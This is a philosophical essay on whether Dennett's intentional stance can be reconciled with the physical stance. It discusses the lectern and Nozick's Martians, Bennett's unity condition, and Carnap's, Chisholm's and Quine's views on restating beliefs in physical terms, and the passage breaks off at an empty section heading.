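# Can the physical and intentional stances be reconciled by redescribing intentional states in physical terms?

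## What are the physical, design and intentional stances?

The physical, design and intentional stances are three ways of predicting what a thing will do. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett set them out in *Intentional Systems* (1971) and built a theory of belief on them in *True Believers* (1981). From the physical stance, one predicts a thing's behaviour from its physical makeup and the laws of physics. From the design stance, one assumes it will work as designed. From the intentional stance, one treats it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, and predicts that it will do what such an agent ought to do.

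We can take all three stances toward a person. The same arm movement can be described as a series of muscle contractions or as hailing a taxi. Philosophers disagree about how these two kinds of description fit together, and much of the difficulty arises because beliefs and desires have a property that muscle contractions seem to lack.

### Intentionality

Intentionality is the property of being about something. As Dennett and Haugeland (1987) put it in *Intentionality*, a belief can be about icebergs, but an iceberg is not about anything. The term covers more than intending to act. An intention to visit Paris has intentionality because it is about Paris, and so do the belief that Paris is crowded and the fear of getting lost there. States like these are called intentional states.

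The philosopher and psychologist Franz Brentano revived the term from medieval philosophy in 1874. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* quotes, he observed that every mental phenomenon has an object. When we judge, we affirm or deny something, and when we desire, we desire something. He thought no physical phenomenon shows anything like this. In a 1911 appendix, he added a remark that has occupied philosophers more than the original claim. If one thing is larger than another or causes it, both must exist, but when someone thinks of something, only the thinker has to exist.

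People have believed in Poseidon, and a person can want a two-ton diamond though none exists. Dennett and Haugeland point out that these states cannot be directed at ideas in the person's head, which do exist, because anyone who wants the diamond already has the idea of it. They also note that what a person believes depends on how the belief presents its object. If I sit next to Jones, and Jones is the Mad Strangler, then I sit next to the Mad Strangler, whatever anybody thinks. But I can believe that Jones is harmless without believing that the Mad Strangler is harmless.

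Later writers often credit Brentano with more than he claimed. Crane, in *Brentano's concept of intentional inexistence*, argues that "intentional inexistence" meant existence *in* the mental act and had nothing to do with objects that fail to exist. Crane adds that Brentano was not concerned with physicalism, the thesis that everything is physical. Twentieth-century philosophers such as W. V. O. Quine read him as saying that nobody can explain the intentional in other terms. So the puzzle about non-existent objects is Brentano's own, at least by 1911, but later philosophers began the debate over whether intentionality has a place in a physical world and attached his name to it.

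### One chess computer, three predictions

Dennett introduced the stances in 1971 through a person who is playing chess against a computer and wants to know its next move.

The player could take the physical stance by tracing the effects of the input energy through every component until the machine printed its reply. Dennett calls this labour pointless and herculean, but it would work in principle. People take this stance toward simpler things all the time, as when a cook knows what will happen to a pot left too long on the burner. Ten years later, Dennett wrote that it is a dogma of the physical sciences that the stance always works in principle, leaving aside quantum indeterminacy as a minor complication.

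A player who knows the machine's program can predict its move with less work, by following the instructions himself, without knowing anything about the wiring. This is the design stance. He can take it at several levels of detail, treating the machine as a set of strategy-generators and consequence-testers, of multipliers and dividers, or of transistors and switches. At every level, he assumes that each part works properly.

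An alarm clock shows the same thing on a smaller scale. Almost anyone can predict when it will ring by glancing at the outside. They don't need to know whether it runs on a spring, a battery or sunlight, because they assume that it will ring when set to ring. If the clock were pumped full of liquid helium, however, they could no longer predict its behavior from its design. They would have to return to the physical stance and work out what extreme cold does to brass or silicon. In general, breakdowns can be predicted only from the physical stance. The design stance also covers hearts, kidneys and stamens, which have functions although no engineer designed them.

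That last extension leaves "function" ambiguous. A part's function may be what a designer intended it to do, or simply what it does for the whole. *The Design Stance and Its Artefacts* separates these meanings and concludes that the design stance then no longer ranks between the physical and intentional stances. The distinction matters for explaining beliefs in terms of functions, because if "function" means a designer's purpose, the explanation already assumes an intentional state.

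By 1971 the best chess programs had become too complex for even their designers to predict from the design stance. The player's only remaining option is the intentional stance, which means asking what the best move would be, given the rules, the goal of checkmate and the information the machine has about the board. This assumes both that the machine will not break down and that its design is good enough to find the best move. The prediction fails if either assumption is false, so it can be wrong about a badly written program that is running exactly as written.

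### How to predict from the intentional stance

In *True Believers*, Dennett gives the general procedure for predicting behavior from the intentional stance. We first decide to treat the thing as a rational agent. We then work out what beliefs and desires it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose. Finally, we predict that it will act to further its goals in the light of its beliefs.

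The intentional stance depends on working out what a thing ought to believe and desire. One assumes that it believes every truth that is relevant to its interests and that its experience has made available to it. Its desires include the obvious ones (survival, food, comfort, the absence of pain) and whatever it believes to be a means to these. A false belief needs a special explanation, which consists mostly of true beliefs. A man who wrongly believes that there is a snake on the barstool believes rightly that he is in a bar, that the stool is a yard away and that he seems to see a snake on it. One also starts by assuming that the thing is perfectly rational, and lowers that estimate as the evidence comes in.

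If a mouse can see a cat waiting at one hole and cheese at another, we can predict that it will go to the cheese without knowing the results of maze experiments. Dennett says we do this by attributing to the mouse beliefs about where the cat and the cheese are, and desires to avoid the cat and eat the cheese.

Predictions of this kind are coarse. We may be able to predict this way, with some confidence, that a politician will side with the unions against her party, but not the exact words of her speech. In chess, these predictions often do not single out one move. But a typical position allows a great many legal moves, of which perhaps half a dozen are worth considering, so narrowing the choice to those is already a considerable achievement.

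### Dennett's definition of a believer

In 1971 Dennett defined an "intentional system" as anything whose behaviour someone could explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. He declined to say whether such a system really had beliefs and desires. The calculation would be the same whether one called the ascribed states beliefs or "Intentional whatnots".

By 1981 Dennett had dropped his earlier caution and held that a true believer is a system "whose behavior is reliably and voluminously predictable via the intentional strategy". On this view, there is no further fact about real belief behind the success of the predictions. Without the qualification "reliably and voluminously", a lectern might count as a believer, since we could predict that it will stay where it is by supposing that it wants to.

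Dennett presents the thesis as a middle way between two views that people usually consider incompatible. On the realist view, having a belief is like having a virus, an internal matter of fact that observers can guess at with more or less success. On the interpretationist view, it is more like having style, where the answer depends on the interests of the person asking. Dennett argues that belief is objective, as realists hold, because people can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance but not whether it would succeed. He also agrees with interpretationists that we can discern a belief only by adopting the stance, and confirm it only by seeing how well the predictions do.

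Dennett admits that his realism is mild. When people seem to deceive themselves or hold contradictory beliefs, the procedure gives no stable answer about what they believe. A stronger realist would insist that such a person has some definite belief that the procedure can't detect. Dennett replies that in these cases there is no fact about exactly what the person believes, and that the absence of such a fact is itself objective.

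The definition seems to include far too much. Dennett accepts that even a thermostat has a handful of very thin beliefs, but he tries to show that this is less of a problem than it looks. The thermostat's supposed belief that the room is too cold could just as well be a belief about the water level in a tank, because the same mechanism, wired to other inputs and outputs, would regulate that instead. If the device were given eyes, ears, some geography and the job of buying its own fuel, it would be harder to install anywhere else without rebuilding it, and its states would come to fit only one environment. Humans are at the far end of that scale, and Dennett thinks they differ from the thermostat only in degree, though enormously.

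This argument places requirements on a believer's internal workings without specifying what those workings are. Dennett thinks some version of the "language of thought" hypothesis, that brains store beliefs in something like sentences, is probably true, but he regards it as a separate empirical claim. Someone can be certain that the intentional stance works on people, and that its success reflects real patterns in their behavior, yet doubt that anything in the brain corresponds to those patterns piece by piece.

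### Determination, reduction and identity

To ask how beliefs stand to physical facts one needs a few terms that philosophers apply well beyond the mind.

One set of facts *determines* another when the second cannot differ unless the first does. The technical term is supervenience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Physicalism* (2001) quotes the philosopher David Lewis's example that two dot-matrix pictures cannot differ in their symmetry unless they differ somewhere in their dots.

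A *reduction* shows what a kind of state consists in, using terms that do not mention that kind. The temperature of a gas, for instance, consists in the average energy of motion of its molecules.

Some facts can determine another fact without that fact reducing to them, as an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reduction* illustrates. Four points have the distances AB = 5, BC = 5, CD = 5 and AD = 15. The distance AC cannot be more than 10, because it cannot exceed AB + BC. It cannot be less than 10 either, because AC + CD must be at least AD. The other four distances therefore fix AC at 10, yet nobody would say that AC *consists in* those distances. Some philosophers think that this gap between determination and reduction does not arise when the facts about a large thing depend on its many small parts. Lewis, in *Reduction of Mind*, says that in such cases supervenience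 is reduction, and complains that "thousands" prefer to talk of supervenience because they hope it avoids reduction.

Token identity is weaker than type identity, and both names come from a distinction used in counting words. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Mind/Brain Identity Theory* gives the example of a telegram reading "love and love and love", which contains two word types and five word tokens. *Token identity* holds when each particular thing of some kind is a physical thing of one sort or another. Every amplifier, for example, is a physical device, though some use valves and others use transistors. *Type identity* holds when the kind itself is a single physical kind. The usual example is that to be lightning is to be a certain sort of electric discharge.

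*Property dualism* is the view that some properties of physical things are neither physical nor reducible to physical properties. Someone who thinks that a cell contains only molecules, but that being alive is a property beyond anything the molecules do, is a property dualist about life. This view is compatible with token identity, since every particular cell is still a physical thing. Showing that each belief is some brain state therefore does not by itself rule out property dualism about belief.

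### Narrow and broad physical vocabulary

The meaning of "physical" is disputed, as the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes. The ambiguity that matters most for the question of the two stances is which terms count as physical. A *narrow* physical vocabulary contains only the terms of physics, such as mass, charge, position and force. A *broad* one admits any term that does not presuppose intentionality, including causal, biological and mathematical terms.

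Lewis illustrates the difference with a footballer who kicks the ball to her teammate. This description already attributes intentional states to her, because "kicks to" implies something about what she wanted and believed. One could instead give the angle of her knee and the velocity of her foot, which leaves out her mind but ties the description to one sort of body. A space alien of another shape could make the same pass without fitting it. Lewis's third description is that her body moved in such a way that, on flat ground in normal gravity with a ball suitably placed, the impact of the foot would have sent the ball to within the teammate's reach. This assumes nothing about her mental states, and would be equally true of a mindless contraption with a foot, thrashing about in free fall.

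Lewis's third description can be given in the broad vocabulary but not in the narrow one. Suppose a belief is whatever state has certain typical causes and certain typical effects on behaviour, with the behaviour described in this third way. Then one could say what a belief is without using any intentional term, and a philosopher who accepted the broad vocabulary would answer that intentional states can be redescribed in physical terms. A philosopher who allowed only mass, charge and position would find that each attempted definition fails for the next creature with a different anatomy. This second philosopher would answer that intentional states cannot be redescribed in physical terms, even though the two could agree about every fact concerning beliefs.

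If physical facts settle which things have beliefs, even though belief is not a concept in physics, the physical and intentional stances could be related in three ways. The intentional stance may reduce to the physical one, so that any claim about beliefs could in principle be restated as a claim about physical processes. Intentional states may be real but irreducible, a further feature of some physical things that no physical account of them captures. Or intentional states may be physical states, which the two stances describe in different terms.

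## Why must physical facts decide which things are agents?

Dennett defines a believer as anything whose behaviour the intentional stance predicts reliably and voluminously. He tested this definition on a lectern. Suppose the lectern is fully rational, believes it stands at the centre of the civilized world, and wants above all to remain there. We would then predict that it will stay put, and it always does. If successful predictions like this are enough to make something a believer, then everything is a believer.

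Dennett excludes the lectern because we learn nothing new about it by taking the intentional stance. We already knew it would do nothing, and we picked a belief and a desire to fit. If someone wheeled it out of the room, we would have to explain its lack of resistance by adding that it considered resistance hopeless, or that it had changed its mind about where the centre is. But with people, animals and chess computers, attributing beliefs and desires is often the only practical way to predict what will happen next.

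### Does it depend on who is predicting?

Whether it is practical to treat something as an agent depends on who is trying to predict it. Someone with no mechanical aptitude may find it helpful to think about what a thermostat wants, while an engineer understands the device without doing so. Good engineers slip into talk of wanting and believing when they work on a space probe, and a better engineer might not need to. A physicist with unlimited powers of calculation, like the one the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined, would not need such talk even for people. If a believer is something we can predict only by attributing beliefs and desires to it, the same thing can be a believer for one observer and not for a cleverer one.

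Dennett concedes that he sometimes wrote as if he accepted this result, but he rejects it because he thinks the success of the intentional stance is an objective matter.

This doesn't rule out the lectern as an agent, though. The intentional stance objectively predicts the lectern's behavior every time. Adopting it just gives no advantage over other methods of prediction, and that depends on which other methods a particular predictor has. Dennett needs a sense in which the lectern fails to qualify as an agent regardless of who is predicting its behavior.

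When the philosopher Mark Richard objected that Dennett could not solve the lectern problem, Dennett replied in *Get Real* (1994) that no single successful prediction counts for much. He argued that people are impressive because one principle, that they will do what is rational, generates as many predictions as anyone wants, and the vast majority do far better than chance. Nobody had to learn these predictions one at a time as laws of psychology. The lectern, by contrast, yields the same prediction every time. That difference doesn't shrink as the observer gets cleverer, so it is a better reason to exclude the lectern than the one Dennett gave in 1981.

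### Nozick's Martians

The American philosopher Robert Nozick raised an extreme version of the worry about clever observers. Suppose Martians arrive who find us as simple as engineers find thermostats. They know physics so well that they don't even need the design stance to predict our behavior. Where we see brokers, buildings and bids on Wall Street, they see swarms of subatomic particles, and they can predict days ahead what ink marks will appear on the paper tape that gives the closing Dow Jones average. They never treat anyone as having a belief. If this means we are not believers from their point of view, then being a believer seems to depend on being observed by someone with limited intelligence.

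Dennett replies that the Martians would be missing a real pattern in what they observe. They watch a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors, and they predict the exact motions of his fingers on the dial and the exact vibrations of his vocal cords. But he could have placed the same order with other movements and sounds, and so could many other people, without changing what the market did next. Dennett compares Martians who do not see this to someone who studies an engine without noticing that various devices can serve as its spark plugs. He adds that what happens next in social life sometimes depends on whether people believe or want a certain thing, and on none of the countless other ways in which they may differ.

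The Martians could work out that the market would have come out the same had the broker dialled with his left hand, and they could work out the result of any other variant we thought of. But physics gives them no reason to put the variants with the same market outcome into one class. That class includes dialling with the left hand but excludes dialling with the usual finger and getting one digit wrong, although the misdial is physically much closer to what the broker actually did.

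The philosopher Edgar Maraguat (2010), in *Dennett y el realismo fisicista*, thinks that Dennett is right against Nozick but that his answer is incomplete. Someone who wants to reduce everything to physics can agree that intentional patterns are objective, but hold that the world contains only non-intentional things, which happen to fall into those patterns. To answer this, Maraguat argues, Dennett must also show that physical patterns are no *more* objective than intentional ones. He thinks the stockbroker argument can be used to show this. A chemist who didn't see how far the atomic events could vary without preventing an oxidation would miss the oxidation, much as the Martians miss the order for shares.

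Maraguat objects that if every science deals in patterns of this kind, chemical elements may seem to be useful fictions, along with beliefs. He also doubts that Dennett wants to go so far, because Dennett elsewhere contrasts beliefs, which he calls abstract, with the "furniture of the physical world". So the Martian story supports the claim that intentional patterns are real but doesn't settle their status relative to physical facts.

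### The contest over Mrs Gardner's phone call

Dennett continues the story with a contest in which a Martian and an Earthling watch Mrs Gardner answer the telephone in her kitchen. They hear her ask whether the caller is coming home within the hour and bringing the boss to dinner, and then tell him to pick up some wine and drive carefully. The Earthling predicts that within an hour a large metal vehicle with rubber tyres will stop on the drive and two human beings will get out, one holding a paper bag with a bottle of alcoholic fluid in it.

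The Martian makes the same prediction, but only after an enormous amount of calculation. For instance, he has to work out that the car will slow down at an intersection five miles away, because otherwise it would hit another vehicle whose course he has also had to plot. The Earthling knows nothing about the intersection, yet he correctly predicts that the person who got out of the car to fetch the bottle will get back in. To anyone without the intentional stance, his success would look like magic. Dennett concludes that human affairs contain patterns that persist through effectively random physical disturbances, and that we describe these patterns in terms of beliefs, desires and intentions.

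Dennett points out a flaw in the story. A Martian who competes with the Earthling already treats him as someone with beliefs and a wish to win, so it is unclear why he can't see Mrs Gardner in the same way. To fix this, Dennett suggests that the Earthling might learn the Martian language and disguise himself as a Martian. An audience member in Oxford objected that if the Martian included the Earthling in his physical calculations, he would have predicted the Earthling's prediction too, and nothing about it would surprise him. Dennett answers that the Martian would see the words come out of his own calculations one at a time, as if on a Ouija board. He would know that the Earthling was going to say a true sentence about a car, but he still would not understand how a lump of mechanism, cut off from nearly all the events that the Martian had needed to know about, managed to produce it.

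Dennett's answer is good, but it shifts the subject slightly, from prediction to explanation. Nozick asked whether the Martians could predict everything, and Dennett allows that they could. He denies that they could explain why a method that takes so little calculation works. Explanation is a more promising place to look for the value of the intentional stance, since better arithmetic would not give the Martians an explanation.

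### Which physical facts matter?

Dennett uses a thermostat to explain what in a person's physical makeup lets the intentional stance work. He imagines making the thermostat more complex until it would be hard to install anywhere else.

An ordinary thermostat has no concept of heat or of a boiler, so Dennett describes its beliefs without those words. It can believe that the A is too F or too G, and that if it wants the A to be more F it should do K. What the letters stand for depends on the equipment the thermostat is connected to. Its belief is about this particular boiler only because somebody connected the thermostat to it.

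Each addition to the device leaves fewer ways of filling in the A, the F and the G that make sense of everything it does. An eye lets it pick out people huddled and shivering in the room, and a general-purpose eye makes the inside of the device vastly more complicated. Some geography lets it conclude that it is probably somewhere cold if it learns that it is in Winnipeg in December. Once the device has more tasks, such as checking the weather stripping, its belief-like states follow from one another and serve as premises for further conclusions.

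Eventually the device and its environment constrain each other. If the device is held in any one state, it needs a very specific environment to operate properly. When its state is free to change, moving it to a different environment will cause its senses to register the change and put it into a new state that suits the new place. Dennett thinks this is what people mean when they say that an organism contains a representation of its surroundings.

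Even for us, the fit between internal states and surroundings is not perfect. The philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that what people there call water has a different chemical composition. If someone instantly swapped you with your double there, you would never notice. Your beliefs about the boiler are about the one in your own cellar because that is the one you have dealings with. What a thing believes therefore depends on its surroundings as well as its insides.

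This gives a physical reason for leaving out the lectern, which has no internal states that track anything around it, but it doesn't give a boundary, since Dennett thinks the thermostat differs from us only in degree. The phrase "operate properly" also raises the same problem as the word "function", because a physical account of belief can't take it to mean doing what someone intended. The account needs a sense of "properly" that doesn't depend on intentions, such as keeping the room warm or staying in one piece.

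### The argument that physics would leave agency out

In March 2014, a post on the blog *Specter of Reason* turned these ideas against Dennett. The post, *The Intentional Stance*, shares its title with one of his books. Its argument can be set out like this:

1. Physical facts decide that a person is a rational agent and that a lectern is not.
2. A complete physical account of a person omits no physical fact.
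3. According to Dennett, we could in principle predict everything a person does from the physical stance, without regarding her as a rational agent.
4. She would still be a rational agent, so the physical account would have omitted something true about her.

The blogger concludes that the account would have to leave out the physical facts that make her an agent, which is impossible if the account is complete.

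*The Intentional Stance* leaves Dennett three options. He can ground agency in the physical stance, but then the intentional stance collapses into the physical one. He can hold that agency is real but irreducible to physical cause and effect. Or he can say that intentional states are intelligible from the physical stance under a different description. The blogger suspects that redescription is Dennett's best option, but doubts that any suitable description is available. The objection is that we could have used physical facts to decide that the lectern isn't an agent only if being an agent were already intelligible from the physical stance. In the blogger's opinion, the design stance doesn't solve the problem either, because calling a thing designed implies that somebody had a purpose for it.

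This source is a short, informal blog post, and its only standing in the literature is the quality of its reasoning. Its author thought, judging only from the abstract, that Paul Yu and Gary Fuller had argued along partly parallel lines in "A Critique of Dennett" (*Synthese*, 1986). That remark is not enough to show that the two arguments share their premises. The post is still useful because it states the whole difficulty in a few sentences and makes it easy to see where one might disagree.

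### Do physical facts decide who is an agent?

Dennett never quite says that physical facts decide which things are agents. He says that the success of the intentional stance is objective, but an objective fact need not be physical. For example, it is an objective fact that seven is prime, and no arrangement of matter makes it so. A property dualist could also hold that facts about belief are objective without being physical.

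Still, we can derive the blogger's first premise from what Dennett does say. Suppose two things are physically exactly alike, and so are their surroundings and histories. If physics fixes what things do (ignoring quantum chance, as Dennett does), both will move in the same way whatever happens to them. Anyone who works out what each ought to believe and want will start from the same information and make the same predictions, so the intentional stance will work equally well on both. Dennett holds that to be a believer is to be something the stance works on, so either both are believers or neither is. There can therefore be no difference in agency without a physical difference somewhere.

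The predictions may depend on the interpreter's standards as well as on the thing. Dennett allows that two cultures with different interests might attribute different beliefs to the same person. But how well each culture's method predicts her is still a matter of fact, and it would be the same for her exact duplicate.

Dennett's later work gives a reason to include histories, since he claims in his 1987 book that we can identify an animal's beliefs only relative to what evolution selected its features for.

 

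Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, rejects the claim, noting that people attributed thoughts and wants to one another for centuries before anyone had a theory of evolution. He thinks such attributions depend on how the animal relates to its actual and possible environments. On this view, the duplicates need only share their present makeup and surroundings. If Dennett is right, the facts that decide agency stretch a long way into the past, but they are still physical.

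The derivation relies heavily on Dennett's definition, which the blog post *The Intentional Stance* rejects. The post argues that a chess computer merely simulates a player, and that we gain nothing by supposing it wants to win, because we know someone programmed it to behave as if it did. This seems wrong about prediction. To predict a move from the idea that the machine is simulating a good player, we have to work out what a good player would do, which is the same calculation we make when we suppose it wants to win. The real disagreement is over whether successful prediction is enough for something to have beliefs. Someone who thinks it isn't needs a different argument that physical facts decide which things are agents.

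### From "decided by" to "statable in"

The second premise, that a complete physical account omits no physical fact, is a truism if a physical fact is a fact stated in physical terms. But then "she is an agent" may not state a physical fact, even if physical facts decide whether it is true. Similarly, four distances between points on a line can fix a fifth, but a list of the four doesn't mention the fifth. If we call the fifth distance a fact "of the same kind" because the others settle it, then the list does omit a fact of that kind, though one we could work out from the four.

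The Martians are in a similar position. Their account of Mrs Gardner contains every physical fact that makes her an agent: how her brain is organised, how it responds to the telephone, what she would do if the caller said something else. They have omitted none of this. They have only failed to say that she is an agent. So the blogger's contradiction does not follow from the four premises alone. It needs a further step:

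*If physical facts decide whether a thing is an agent, then that it is an agent can be stated from the physical stance.*

The objection to redescription rests on the same step. The blogger argues that agency "should be intelligible under the physical stance" because physical facts could not otherwise decide whether the lectern is an agent.

The step's plausibility depends on what "stated" requires. Dennett grants a very weak version of it. He is willing to suppose that, for any prediction from the intentional stance, some unimaginably long but finite list of physical conditions, joined by "or", would predict exactly as well. He replies "So what?", because the universe will eventually run down, and so a finite list of the same sort exists for "is a herbivore" and "reproduces asexually", yet nobody concludes that biologists are describing something unreal. The list also fails to explain what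 the short description explains. Dennett says that the Martians could generate every item and notice a simple regularity in the list, but be unable to account for it.

Such a list might count as the "other description" that the blogger could not find, since it uses only physical terms and is true of the right things. But nobody could write it down, and the only known way to tell which items belong on it is to take the intentional stance and see which cases come out as agents. The blogger's word "intelligible" suggests something better than a list, perhaps a description in the broad physical vocabulary, which covers causes and functions as well as particles. Maraguat observes that Dennett's own examples of the physical stance include a pot on a stove, and physics has no category of pots. If descriptions from the physical stance can mention pots, they may be able to mention a good deal more.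 The lectern case does not show whether there must be a usable description if physical facts decide which things are agents.

### Bennett's unity condition

Bennett, who considers himself an ally of Dennett, thinks much of the trouble comes from talk of "stances", which makes it sound as if we could treat anything as an agent if we liked. He wants a condition that a thing must meet before we are entitled to treat it as one.

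Chemical explanations of behaviour go deeper than explanations by beliefs and allow more precision. Bennett considers four answers to the question of why we shouldn't always prefer them. The first is that chemistry can't explain some human movements, which he says nobody now believes. The second is that we often don't know the chemistry, which is true but makes explanations by beliefs a stopgap. The third is that we need no justification for using explanations by beliefs, and he thinks Dennett too often sounds as if he held this view. Bennett's own answer is that explanations by beliefs and desires group episodes that chemistry would not. An animal that wants food may run, climb, dig or keep still, in response to various sights, smells and sounds. No single chemical explanation covers all these episodes while excluding those unrelated to food.

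Bennett's unity condition, stated in *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, is that a system has genuine intentionality only if some class of its inputs and outputs falls under a single intentional account but not under any one mechanistic generalization. The intentional account is that the system acted each time because it thought that doing so was the way to get a certain kind of goal.

We can say that a thermostat tries to keep the room near 68 degrees, but we can also say that its switch closes at 66 and opens at 70, which covers all the same behaviour without mentioning a goal. Bennett thinks an intentional account is false when a single mechanical account covers the same behaviour, so by his standard the thermostat is not an agent. Neither is a lectern, since one mechanical generalization covers its staying where it is. Dennett, by contrast, allows the thermostat a few thin beliefs.

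Bennett's more interesting case is a chameleon that shoots out its tongue and catches a fly. It seems to want the fly and to think that this is how to get it. If we then learn that one simple mechanism ties the tongue's direction to the fly's position, Bennett expects thoughtful people to respond, "Oh, so that's all it was!" He takes this response as evidence for his condition. The condition can be met to different degrees. A pattern that draws on thousands of mechanisms is a clear case of intentionality, and many animals fall somewhere in between.

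The British philosopher Christopher Peacocke objected that a creature with only one way of catching flies could still have real thoughts about them. Bennett sees little reason to credit the creature with thoughts if it makes one kind of movement in response to one kind of stimulus. But if it makes that movement in response to a wide variety of clues, the clues have nothing in common except that they are evidence of a fly, so the creature satisfies the condition. The American philosopher Donald Davidson worried that an animal might lose its beliefs when we discovered how it worked. Bennett answers that the existence of a single mechanism is what matters, whether or not we know about it.

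That answer gives Bennett a test with the same result for an engineer, a child and a Martian, which Dennett's original ground for excluding the lectern did not provide. It also guides which mental states we attribute. If a monkey's warning cry only ever sends its companions up trees, we should say that the monkey wants them in the trees. Bennett argues that we can say it wants them to *believe* there is a leopard nearby only if there are cases in which they would use that information in other ways.

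Bennett's criterion depends on what counts as one mechanistic generalization. Dennett's endless list of physical conditions would cover everything a food-seeking animal does, and if the list counted as a single generalization, nothing would have beliefs. Bennett rules it out by requiring that the inputs belong to one sensory kind and the outputs to one kind of movement, or to kinds that differ only in a few measurable respects. On his criterion, physical facts could decide that an animal is an agent because its behaviour has no unified mechanical description. The blogger's step from "decided by" to "statable in" would fail if the statement had to be unified in this way, but not if a list were enough. Even if the step fails, agency might still have a physical description, because Bennett's requirement concerns kinds of stimulus and movement, and a description in terms of causes and functions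 might unify the animal's behaviour in another way.

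## Can statements about beliefs be restated in physical terms?

The German philosopher Rudolf Carnap held in the early 1930s that we can restate every sentence about a mind as a sentence about a body. Carnap belonged to the Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers and scientists who thought that a sentence means no more than observation can test. If he was right, we can say anything from the physical stance that we can say from the intentional one.

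### Carnap's physical-language thesis

In *Psychology in Physical Language*, Carnap (1932) counts one sentence as a translation of another if fixed rules let us deduce each from the other. A definition is a rule of this kind, because it lets us replace a word wherever it occurs. So his thesis is that every psychological term has a definition that leads back, directly or through other definitions, to physical terms.

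Carnap compares the sentences "This wooden support is very firm" and "Mr. A is now excited." When we call the support firm, we mean that it has a physical structure that, among other things, keeps a slight load from noticeably distorting it. Nobody thinks there is also a hidden power of firmness behind the structure. Carnap wants us to treat excitement the same way. Mr. A's body, and especially his nervous system, is in a state that goes with a fast pulse and fast breathing, and that disposes him to move about in agitation and to give vehement and factually unsatisfactory answers to questions.

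An obvious objection was that nobody in 1932 knew which brain processes make up excitement. Carnap agreed that he could not yet translate the sentence into chemical formulae. But we can describe a physical state by what it disposes a body to do, just as we can describe a support as firm without knowing its microstructure. His translations therefore belong to the broad physical vocabulary.

Carnap's argument for the thesis relies on the Vienna Circle's view that a sentence means only what can be tested. He argues that we can test whether Mr. A is excited only by observing his face, his handwriting, his pulse and so on. If Mr. A tells us that he is excited, his words are more sounds to observe. Anything further the sentence was meant to say would be untestable, and so, for Carnap, meaningless. Few philosophers now accept that theory of meaning. Without it, the thesis depends on whether anyone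 can produce the physical definitions it requires.

Carnap's sample definition is flawed because an answer can be factually unsatisfactory only if it means something, and "means" is not a physical term even in the broad sense. He also picked an easy case, since his definition never mentions what Mr. A is excited *about*, but nobody can define a belief without mentioning what it is about.

### The belief that it will rain

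Suppose a woman is about to leave the house, and we want to say in terms of her behaviour what it is for her to believe that it will rain. We might begin like this:

*She believes that it will rain if and only if she is disposed to take an umbrella.*

But she may enjoy getting wet. We could add that she is disposed to take an umbrella *if she wants to stay dry*. The definition still fails if she thinks the umbrella in the stand is a walking stick, so we add that she believes it is an umbrella and that umbrellas keep off rain. She may also be going to a job interview and would rather arrive damp than carry anything, so we add that she has no stronger desire that conflicts with this one. We deal with each counterexample by adding a desire or another belief to the definition.

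Defining the desires in the same way would reintroduce the belief we set out to define. If we define wanting to stay dry as being disposed to carry umbrellas and stand in doorways, we have to add that a person with this desire does these things only when she believes that it is raining or soon will be.

In *Perceiving* (1957), the American philosopher Roderick Chisholm argues that every attempt to restate statements about beliefs in physical terms is circular. He allows that we can sometimes translate intentional talk. "The cash register knows that 7 and 5 are 12" means only that if you press the right keys, a slip marked "12" comes out. He thinks that no similar translation works for people, and that inventing new terms doesn't help. We could say that a man's "perceptual environment is deer-inclusive" instead of saying that he takes something to be a deer, but we would use that phrase only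 to describe minds.

The British philosopher R. B. Braithwaite had suggested a way to define belief without listing particular actions. Roughly, a person believes something if she acts in a way that would tend to satisfy her "springs of action" if it were true, but not if it were false. Chisholm's counterexample is people who went over Niagara Falls. They believed, correctly, that the water at the bottom was deep, and they wished to survive, but going over the falls did not tend to satisfy that wish. "Springs of action" also has to be defined without mentioning wishes.

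Chisholm thought that expectation offered the best hope of a definition because it seems simple. Suppose Jones expects to meet his aunt at the railway station within twenty-five minutes. Perhaps this means his body is in a state that would be fulfilled if he met her there or disrupted if he didn't, and a physiologist could explain "fulfilled" and "disrupted". But Jones might meet his aunt and take her for someone else, so we have to add that he recognises her. He might also meet her at the station while believing he is at the bus terminal, and be surprised to see her, so we have to add a belief about where he is. And if he doesn't much care about his aunt, failing to meet her may not disturb him unless we add that he is looking for her.

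Chisholm argues that we can't define beliefs by what people say, because we seem to need beliefs to explain what their words mean. In 1955, Carnap defined the meaning of a word for a speaker as the condition a thing must meet for the speaker to be willing to apply the word to it. On this definition, if Karl, a German speaker, mistakes a fox for a dog and calls it "Hund", he applies the word correctly. The natural repair is to say that Karl uses "Hund" for what he *believes* to be a dog. Carnap later conceded that we should define what a word designates in terms of belief.

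Chisholm concluded that until someone produces a successful definition, we have some justification for thinking that intentional terms can't be explained in other terms, though he didn't claim to have proved it. His conclusion seems about right, since repeated failures are evidence but don't rule out untried methods. One such method is to define all the mental terms together, by the causes and effects of the states they refer to, instead of one at a time.

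### Quine's two conclusions

Quine agreed with Chisholm that intentional terms can't be explained without using other intentional terms. In 1960 he pointed out that one could conclude from this that intentional talk is indispensable and needs a science of its own. He drew the opposite conclusion, that intentional talk has no proper basis and a science of it would be empty.

Quine's reasons start from the difference between quoting someone and reporting what she said. A direct quotation records a physical event, almost as we might record a bird call. To report that she said it would rain, we imagine ourselves in her state of mind and then choose our own words. We do the same with a mouse when we say it is afraid of the cat. How far our words may depart from hers depends on why we are reporting what she said. He thought there is sometimes no answer to whether such a report is true, even when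 we know all the circumstances.

Quine connected this with a problem about translation. A linguist among people who say "Gavagai" when a rabbit runs past could translate the term as "rabbit" or as "undetached rabbit part". If she adjusts the rest of her translations to match, both versions will fit everything the speakers are disposed to say. Asking whether they use the term for what they believe to be rabbits would help only if there were a fact about what they believe beyond all their dispositions to speak, and Quine saw no scientific reason to assume one. He did not object to everyday talk of beliefs, but he thought that a description of the ultimate structure of reality should mention only the physical constitution and behaviour of organisms.

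Both conclusions follow from the failure of definitions only if intentional terms need definitions to have a place in physical science. Yet water is H₂O, even though people talked about it for thousands of years without any idea of hydrogen and oxygen. Nobody could have translated their sentences into chemistry by thinking about what they meant. Quine's point about translation is more serious, because it suggests that there may be no determinate fact for science to discover.

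### From translation to sufficient conditions

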